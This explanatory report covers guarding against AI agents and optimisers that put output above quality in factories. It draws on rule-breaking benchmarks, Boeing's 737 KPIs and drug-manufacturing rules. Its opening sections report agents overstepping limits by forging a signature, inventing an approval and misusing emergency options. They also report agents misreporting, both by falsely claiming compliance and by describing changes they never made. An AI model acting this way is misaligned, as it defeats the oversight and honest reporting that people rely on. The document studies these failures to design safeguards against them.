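The agents that broke the rule had nearly always seen it. When they were under pressure to finish and the rule was in a document, it had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool in 98% of violations. With the rule in a document, violation rates ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to 90% for gpt-oss-120b.

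Agents often got round a rule by using an emergency option meant for other situations. In one run, an agent tried to release 14 orders by signing in the name of an authorised employee. The tool rejected the signature, so the agent released the orders through the emergency option. In another run, an agent recorded an approval that a finance director had never given. Lee and colleagues also had a language model examine the final reports from 178 violations that occurred only under the pressure to finish. In 60 of these reports, about a third, the agent falsely stated that it had complied. Only 67 disclosed the violation.

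One of the seven simulated organisations is a manufacturer, with 15 of the scenarios, but the paper gives no separate rate for it.

### Tests closer to a factory

None of these figures measures how often agents break rules in factories, and there seems to be no published test of an agent with an output target on a working production line. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) comes closest. It let agents change settings on a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. The agents had to bring humidity or temperature into a target range, so the test involved no products or pressure to produce more.

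A separate program checked every command in a fixed order. The setting had to be on the list for that run and the value within its range. The program also checked whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the command respected limits on the size and frequency of changes. It then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command. It refused 25 of 61 commands, including 15 for settings the agent was not allowed to change. The refusals show that the program was necessary, but they do not show defiance, because the agents had not been told these limits in advance. The agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs.

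The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it issued no commands. For four of those changes, it included values it had supposedly read back from the plant.

A check on commands also needs current readings from the machine. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of setting a machine to 100 rpm, which is safe only while nothing interrupts the light beam that guards the machine. They tested four small language models on 15 commands, each paired with one safe and one unsafe machine state. No model could reliably tell the two apart without being given the state. With the state and the rules, the models judged between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. An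 ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15, as expected, because the same rules defined the right answers. Taukoor and colleagues did not run the commands on any machine.

*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) points out that functional-safety standards assume control logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively, but an agent's behaviour is too open-ended for that. It proposes two solutions, changing the standards to accept statistical evidence or letting agents work only above simpler components that engineers can certify. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) applies a similar separation to an assistant that writes code for factory controllers. The assistant can give advice and show code, but an engineer has to start the compiler and confirm that the code may go to the machine.

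### A specification for releasing batches

Suppose a factory makes steel shafts in batches of 2,500 and wants an agent to release them for shipping. The only requirement is that no more than 0.1% of shafts are too thick. The factory uses the earlier test for normally distributed diameters, in which the average diameter of 119 sampled shafts must be at least 3.5 standard deviations below the maximum allowed diameter.

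| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | Release 20 batches a week. |
| Rule, in the agent's main instruction | Release a batch only if its sample meets the 3.5 standard deviation test. You cannot grant exceptions. |
| The agent may write to | The order in which batches go to the gauge, release requests and hold reports |
| The agent may not write to | Machine settings, the choice of shafts, gauge results, the test threshold, quality records and approvals |
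| The controller enforces | The shipping gate opens only for a batch on this week's list, with one complete sample that passes the test and no hold from the quality department. |
| If the target is out of reach | File a hold report. This completes the task. |

The instruction states the rule even though the gate enforces it, because agents broke rules much less often when the rules were in the instruction than in a separate document. Including it should reduce bad requests, but the factory relies on the gate to stop bad batches. A small program calculates the test result directly from the gauge's data and passes it to the gate's controller. The agent has no emergency release option. If the factory needs one, the quality department controls it through a login that the agent cannot use.

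The limit of one sample per batch matters as much as the threshold. A batch in which exactly 0.1% of shafts are too thick has about a 5% chance of passing. If the agent could order new samples until one passed, ten attempts would raise that chance to about 40%, and the agent would not have to falsify a record or change the test. Only the quality department should be able to order a second sample.

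The target also has to leave room for good batches that fail by chance. A batch whose average is 4 standard deviations below the maximum has only about three shafts in 100,000 that are too thick, and it passes about 98% of the time. Even if all 20 batches in a week were this good, at least one would fail in about one week in three. A factory that makes exactly 20 batches and requires 20 releases would therefore often put the agent in the situation these benchmarks create, where it can reach the target only by breaking a rule. Making 21 batches would reduce the chance of falling short to about 6%.

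Suppose the factory makes 20 batches one week and the fourteenth comes out at 3.2 standard deviations. The agent releases the other 19 and files a hold report for that one. Software copies the batch number, the test result and the shortfall of one batch into the report from the gauge and gate records. The agent can add a likely cause and suggest what to do next, such as measuring all 2,500 shafts and removing the thick ones, but the quality department decides. The software that runs the agent accepts the report as the end of the task and doesn't prompt the agent to keep trying.

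Accepting hold reports could make it too easy for the agent to finish without releasing anything. The gate's program should therefore list every batch that has passed but is still unreleased after an hour. Managers should count releases from the gate's records, not from the agent's summary.

The gate can't detect a cracked shaft or a gauge that reads too low, so the factory still needs independent audits of shipped goods. An agent could also persuade a person to release a failed batch, much as the model in the drug-trial scenario explained away 25 laboratory results. Anyone asked to override the gate should see the measurements before the agent's explanation.

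Before the agent handles real batches, the factory can test it in a simulation that uses the same instructions and tools and includes weeks when the target is impossible to meet. Some runs should cover many weeks with a rising target. The testers should count attempts to release failed batches or change records, even when the gate or the permissions block them. Thirty independent runs without an attempt would rule out attempts in more than about 10% of runs under those conditions, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs. The factory should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

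## Making speed increases depend on quality results

The limits described so far apply to an approved range of speeds. Managers will eventually want to exceed that range because staff have gained experience, equipment has improved or orders have grown. A safe rule allows the line to speed up only after its quality measures have stayed within their limits for a set period at the current speed, and requires it to slow down or stop when any measure goes outside its limit.

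The waiting period between speed increases has to be longer than the slowest quality measure takes to show a change. Suppose a line runs at 100 units an hour and its managers add five units an hour every two weeks, but complaints take 30 days to arrive. If the first increase causes misplaced components, the line will be running at 115 by the time a customer complains about one. With six weeks between increases, it would still be at 105. No practical waiting period is long enough to reveal a solder joint that cracks after eighteen months, so the factory also needs lifetime tests on units made at the new speed.

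Waiting also reduces the role of luck. If a line that ought to fail a monthly review has a one-in-ten chance of passing, it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing three in a row. But good lines sometimes fail by chance too. If a good line has a 5% chance of failing each of six independent measures, it will fail at least one in about 26% of reviews. Managers who haven't planned for such delays may be tempted to loosen a threshold when it holds up an increase.

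When a measure fails, the line should return at once to the last speed that passed, and the waiting period should start again. This loses some output if the slowdown was unnecessary, but keeping an unjustified speed increase sends defects to customers.

### The door-plug accident

Boeing's 737 programme has worked under a rule that makes speed increases depend on quality results since an accident in January 2024. People and production schedules set the pace there, not an AI, so the case is evidence about the rule but not about AI optimisers.

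On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing.

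Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the technicians assigned to such work was on shift. Nobody made the required record of the job, so no inspector checked it and the missing bolts escaped detection. Boeing then delivered the aircraft, and the plug crept upwards over 154 flights before it came off, as Funk (2025) reported in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing*.

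The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's poor training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also found that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had been ineffective at making Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts. The stated probable cause does not include production speed.

Funk reports that workers told investigators they felt pressure to work too fast and to do jobs they weren't qualified for. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever removed a door plug, and that person was on holiday at the time. One door installer had never been told to take shortcuts but described pressure on everyone to keep the line moving.

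A survey from May 2024 suggests that the pressure continued after the accident. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the answers of about 2,100 Boeing manufacturing staff. Only 47% responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." The other 53% may include neutral answers, so the survey doesn't show that most teams lowered their standards. But Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant".

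Boeing was building far fewer aircraft at the time of these answers than in 2018, when it made up to 52 a month. Staff can therefore feel rushed even when production is slow, for example if they lack training, parts or tools. Slowing a line without fixing such shortages would leave much of the NTSB's probable cause unaddressed.

### The cap and the six measures

The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month soon after the accident. It also ordered Boeing to write a plan for improving safety and quality, which the two discussed in May 2024, according to the FAA (2024). Boeing included six KPIs in the plan and told investors in July 2025 that it had agreed them with the FAA, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

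The definitions below come from Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, which the company updated in July 2026. The last column adds ways each number could improve without the aircraft getting better.

| KPI | What it measures | How it could improve while aircraft do not |
|---|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of current staff whom Boeing considers proficient in core skills | Managers lower the standard for proficiency |
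| Notice of escape rework hours | Time spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories | Staff log repairs as normal work, or notice fewer faults |
| Supplier shortages | Shortages per day from the same sources | Staff accept doubtful parts |
| Rework hours per airplane | Time spent on rework in final assembly | Staff log repairs as normal work, or notice fewer faults |
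| Travelers at factory rollout | Unfinished jobs that leave final assembly with the aircraft | Staff mark jobs complete too early |
| Ticketing performance | Quality escapes per aircraft at the final airworthiness check, before delivery | Inspectors look less closely |

Each KPI has criteria that trigger corrective action, but Boeing gives no numbers for them. Hamilton, writing for the aviation news site Leeham News, complained that the company had released little data to support its reports of progress. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the criteria are, or whether they have changed.

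### Whether Boeing could game the KPIs

No public evidence shows that Boeing manipulated the six KPIs, but a six-week FAA audit in early 2024 found weaknesses that would have made this possible. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes several of the findings. One Boeing procedure let staff delete quality records that the company had to keep. In another case, a mechanic who could not take a required measurement marked the job complete anyway, because somebody would check it later. The mechanic may not have been thinking of any target, but the same habit would reduce the count of unfinished jobs.

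In some parts of Boeing's production, workers inspected their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this appeared to be a conflict of interest, but told the subcommittee it had found no "subversion of the rules" in how Boeing assigned inspections. The FAA usually announced its routine audits one to two weeks ahead, which gives a factory time to prepare, but it gave only about 48 hours' notice of the special audit.

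The KPIs partly check one another. If assembly workers overlook a fault, rework hours go down, but the fault may turn up at the final check and count against ticketing performance. This protection works best when the final inspectors are independent. The FAA had taken over the final sign-off from Boeing, and in September 2025 it announced that the two would issue the certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). If FAA inspectors regularly found more escapes per aircraft in their weeks than Boeing's found in theirs, Boeing's inspectors would probably be missing some.

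A more serious gap is that none of the six KPIs counts faults that airlines find after delivery, so the missing bolts would not have shown up in any of them. The proficiency KPI could also look good while nobody on shift knew how to do a rare job. The six critical skills in Boeing's enhanced training include drilling, sealing and torque, but not opening and closing door plugs.

Boeing now audits a random selection of documented part removals. These audits check whether staff follow the process after making a record, but the removal that led to the accident had no proper record. To find such cases, an auditor has to look for signs of work on the aircraft and then search for the paperwork.

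Boeing reports 40% fewer defects in 737 fuselage assembly than in 2025, after adding inspection points where workers build the fuselages. More inspection would normally raise the number of recorded defects, so this fall is better evidence of improved quality than one that followed a cut in inspection, although the figure comes from Boeing itself.

### What set the pace

For most of 2024 the cap did not limit production. Output was well below it because of investigations and a machinists' strike, according to Newsday. Argus Media's *Boeing hits target build rate on 737 MAX in 2Q* (2025) adds that Boeing had slowed its intake of parts from its main supplier to focus on quality, and that the strike stopped production until mid-December. Boeing reached 38 a month in May 2025.

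Boeing may have reached 38 planes a month once before. Abraham's *Boeing slowed production of 737 Max to 31 planes per month* relayed a report that the factory did so in February 2025 but soon fell back to 31, after unfinished jobs in wing production rose sharply. If so, Boeing followed the second part of the rule by slowing down when a problem appeared. But Reuters' *Boeing denies drop in output after report of 737 setback* reports that the company denied its output had fluctuated.

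The clearest sign that a KPI affected the pace came that July. Aerospace America (2025) reported that one KPI, which it did not name, was below its threshold, and that Boeing was addressing this before asking to build 42 a month. Boeing also wanted to show that it could build 38 a month steadily. The FAA's review took time too, and the agency's head described it as going "as fast as we can reasonably move" (American Machinist, *FAA Holding Up Boeing’s Production Rate*, 2025). The FAA allowed 42 a month in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

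Boeing kept production at 42 737s a month through the winter. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors that all the KPIs "stayed green" during that time, according to AirInsight (2026). Before the final FAA review, which it passed in May 2026, the company tested its system at a rate of 47 a month (AviationPros). It planned to raise the monthly rate by five aircraft at a time, about six months apart. Ortberg expected to reach 47 within a couple of months, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

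That did not happen, and Ortberg said wing production was the reason. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported in September that the Renton factory could not make wings fast enough to supply the line consistently. In October, Ortberg postponed the target to early 2027, according to KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production* (2026). EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026) reports that Boeing delivered 367 of the jets in the first nine months of 2026, or about 41 a month, and now plans the next step, to 52 a month, for the second half of 2027.

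The KPIs and the FAA's reviews therefore seem to have limited production from May 2025 to May 2026. Before that, the main limits were the strike, the investigations and the supply of sound parts, and since then it has been the supply of wings. The case shows that a quality rule can delay a production increase even at a company with thousands of aircraft on order, but not yet whether the rule would bring the rate back down if a KPI turned red while Boeing had plenty of wings.

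Bottlenecks and quality are also hard to separate. If Boeing pushed aircraft down the line while their wings were late, workers would have to finish jobs out of sequence, and the counts of unfinished jobs and rework hours would probably rise. The wing shortage may even help keep the KPIs within their limits by holding the rate down. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing uses a safety risk assessment to decide when it is stable enough to move to the next rate. Outsiders can't see how much weight that assessment gives to bottlenecks and how much to quality.

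Quality work also takes up production capacity. Boeing once hoped to build 57 aircraft a month at Renton, but its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has ruled this out "with our current safety and quality processes", according to AviationPros. Boeing is instead opening a fourth line at another factory.

### Stopping the line at a defect

Boeing's KPIs describe the health of a whole production system over weeks or months, while Toyota's best-known safeguard works on a single car within about a minute. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. If they can't solve it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops.

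This design suits the persistent failures that Kim and Gershwin describe, in which every part is bad until someone repairs the machine. If inspection comes right after the machine and catches 90% of defective units, a line that stops at the first reject would make about 1.1 bad parts, on average, after a tool breaks.

Stopping for every random defect loses more output and prevents fewer defects. On the invented line at 119 units an hour, inspection rejects about one unit an hour even when nothing has changed. If each stop takes two minutes, the line loses about 3.5% of its output. The factory could instead stop only when inspection rejects two units in a row. If defects are independent, this would happen by chance about once every four and a half days, while a broken tool would still stop the line after 2.3 bad parts on average. Toyota accepts frequent stops partly because each one gives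 workers a chance to find and remove a cause, which makes later stops rarer.

A stop also gives workers an alternative to improvising. At Renton, a crew with nobody qualified to close the door plug could have held the aircraft until a qualified worker was available. Boeing now has a procedure with a similar purpose, in which staff assess the hazards before an aircraft moves to the next position on the line. The company reports more than 10,000 of these assessments and says the number of unfinished jobs on 737s at rollout has halved since March 2024.

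Any such system depends on people being willing to use it. If workers are blamed for stopping the line, they will stop it less often and the record will look better. Similarly, if an optimiser loses points for downtime and can adjust the camera that triggers a stop, it can raise its score by making the camera less sensitive. The trigger therefore belongs with the other inspection settings, outside the optimiser's control.

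### Approved ranges in drug manufacturing

Drug makers rely more on fixing the permitted settings in advance. The international guideline ICH Q8 describes a "design space", the combinations of material properties and process settings that the manufacturer has shown will give acceptable quality. Once a regulator has approved the design space, the manufacturer can adjust settings within it without seeking approval again. Moving outside it counts as a change and normally requires new approval.

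The range has to cover combinations, because settings that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose a machine sprays a coating onto tablets and dries them with warm air. Spraying quickly with hot air works, and so does spraying slowly with cooler air, but spraying quickly with cooler air leaves the tablets sticky. If the company approved separate ranges for spray rate and temperature, an optimiser rewarded for speed and penalised for energy use would choose that combination. An approved set of combinations would exclude it.

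Within an approved range, software can change settings every few minutes without a review. But the range depends on the trials behind it and can become unsafe as machines wear or materials change, so it needs the margins described earlier. The range also does not determine when it should be extended, which Boeing's rule addresses.

In July 2025, the European Commission published draft rules on AI in medicine production for consultation, as Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, models that keep learning in use and generative AI, including language models, should not be used for these purposes. The draft would also require a model to perform at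 least as well as the process it replaces.

Under that draft, a drug maker could use a frozen model to classify tablets, and probably to recommend settings within an approved range. It could not control a critical step with software that refits its model after every cycle, as the injection-moulding optimiser described earlier does. Any final text may differ from the draft, so manufacturers should check the version in force.

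A factory can combine the three designs. The optimiser adjusts the speed freely within an approved range, a serious or repeated defect stops the line, and managers extend the range only after the quality measures have stayed within their limits for the full waiting period.

### When to activate a system that learns

Banning learning avoids the question of when a learning system is good enough to make decisions. Bordone (2025), in *An Integrated Model for the Performance Evaluation of Manufacturing Systems*, studied that question by simulating a Bosch line that assembles hydrogen injectors for vehicles. The line starts with a fixed inspection rule based on tolerances and later switches to an AI inspection system whose error rate falls as the line makes more parts.

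Bordone compared switching after 840 parts with switching after 2,240, using 20 simulated runs for each. The risk measure was the sum of false alarms, weighted 0.22, and missed defects, weighted 0.78, over the whole period. Switching later reduced this total by 3.5% and steady throughput by less than 1%, from 7.88 to 7.83 parts an hour.

The result depends on how missed defects and false alarms are weighted. Early activation is better once the false-alarm weight exceeds 0.27, meaning that a missed defect costs less than about 2.7 times as much as a false alarm. With equal weights, late activation would raise the total risk by 18%. Bordone derived the original weights from machine time alone, at €1.02 for a missed defect and €0.30 for a false alarm. A defect that reaches a customer usually costs far more than a few minutes of rework, which would strengthen the case for late activation. If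 only missed defects counted, the results imply that late activation would reduce the total risk by about 19%.

Never activating the AI gave the lowest total risk over the simulated period, but throughput was only about 7 parts an hour. The AI eventually made fewer errors than the fixed rule, so it might have done better in a longer simulation.

These findings come from assumed learning curves, not a working AI. Bordone assumed that the AI's chance of missing a defect starts at 15% and falls almost to zero, with half of the improvement complete after 2,232 parts. The curve is the same whether or not the AI is active, so by the late switch the system has made half of this improvement without causing any harm. A real system would improve while inactive only if somebody kept giving it the true test results.

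Bordone's recommended sequence is still sensible. The AI first makes predictions that nobody acts on, so staff can compare them with actual results. It then makes decisions under supervision, and only after that becomes part of normal operation. The same sequence works for widening an optimiser's range of speeds. The optimiser can recommend faster settings for some weeks while the line stays at its current speed, and engineers can test a few of them in supervised trials.

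### Signs that speed is overriding quality

The strongest warning is a fall in recorded defects while returns rise, which suggests that inspection is catching a smaller share of defects. Suppose inspection rejects 3% of the units made in January and 2% of those made in April. Within six months, customers return 20 of the 10,000 units shipped from January's production and 36 of the 12,000 shipped from April's. The rejection rate has fallen by a third, but the return rate has risen by half, from 0.2% to 0.3%.

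To see whether a speed increase has led to more returns, the factory has to group returns by production date and compare the groups after the same time in use. Counting returns by the month they arrive would mix products made at different speeds, and the count would grow with sales even if quality stayed the same. Because returns arrive late, a factory that suspects a problem should run seeded defects through inspection the same day.

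Growing rework is an earlier sign. It is best measured in hours per unit, as in Boeing's KPI, because total hours rise with output anyway. An increase may only mean that inspection has improved, but then the catch rate for seeded defects should have risen too. If the catch rate is unchanged and rework per unit has risen since the last speed increase, the line is probably making more defects. Unfinished jobs passed to the next stage need the same attention, because they make the current stage look faster than it is.

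When a setting on a working line stays at the edge of its permitted range for weeks, that is as much a warning as it was in the simulations described earlier, especially if somebody then asks to widen the range. In the moulding example, a request to lower the minimum cooling time would have been a reason to test more covers for warping.

Staff may notice trouble before any of these numbers change. A short anonymous survey, like the one at Boeing, can show whether staff think schedule pressure lowers standards and whether they have the training and tools they need. The trend on one production line is more informative than a single percentage.

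### A checklist for speed increases

The reviewers' pay should not depend on output. If they cannot answer yes to every question, the line should stay at its current speed.

1. Has every quality measure stayed within its written threshold for the whole waiting period, and has everyone left the thresholds and definitions unchanged during that time?
2. Is the waiting period longer than the delay of the slowest routine measure, and have units made at the proposed speed passed lifetime tests for dangerous latent defects?
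3. Does inspection catch seeded defects as reliably at the proposed speed as at the current one?
4. Have independent auditors examined shipped units without giving notice?
5. Have auditors also started from finished products and looked for work that nobody recorded?
6. Does every shift include someone trained for rare jobs, or a rule that the job waits until someone is?
7. Can any worker stop the line without a penalty, and does the optimiser have no control over what triggers a stop?
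8. Has the line completed a supervised trial at the proposed speed, including the combinations of settings that the optimiser is likely to choose?
9. Do engineers know why each setting at the edge of its range is there, and what evidence supports that limit?
10. Can every earlier stage keep up with the new speed without passing on unfinished work?
11. If the software learns during use, have staff compared its latest version with true results before letting it act?
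12. Has the factory written down which results will force a slowdown, the speed to which the line will return, and who can approve the next increase?
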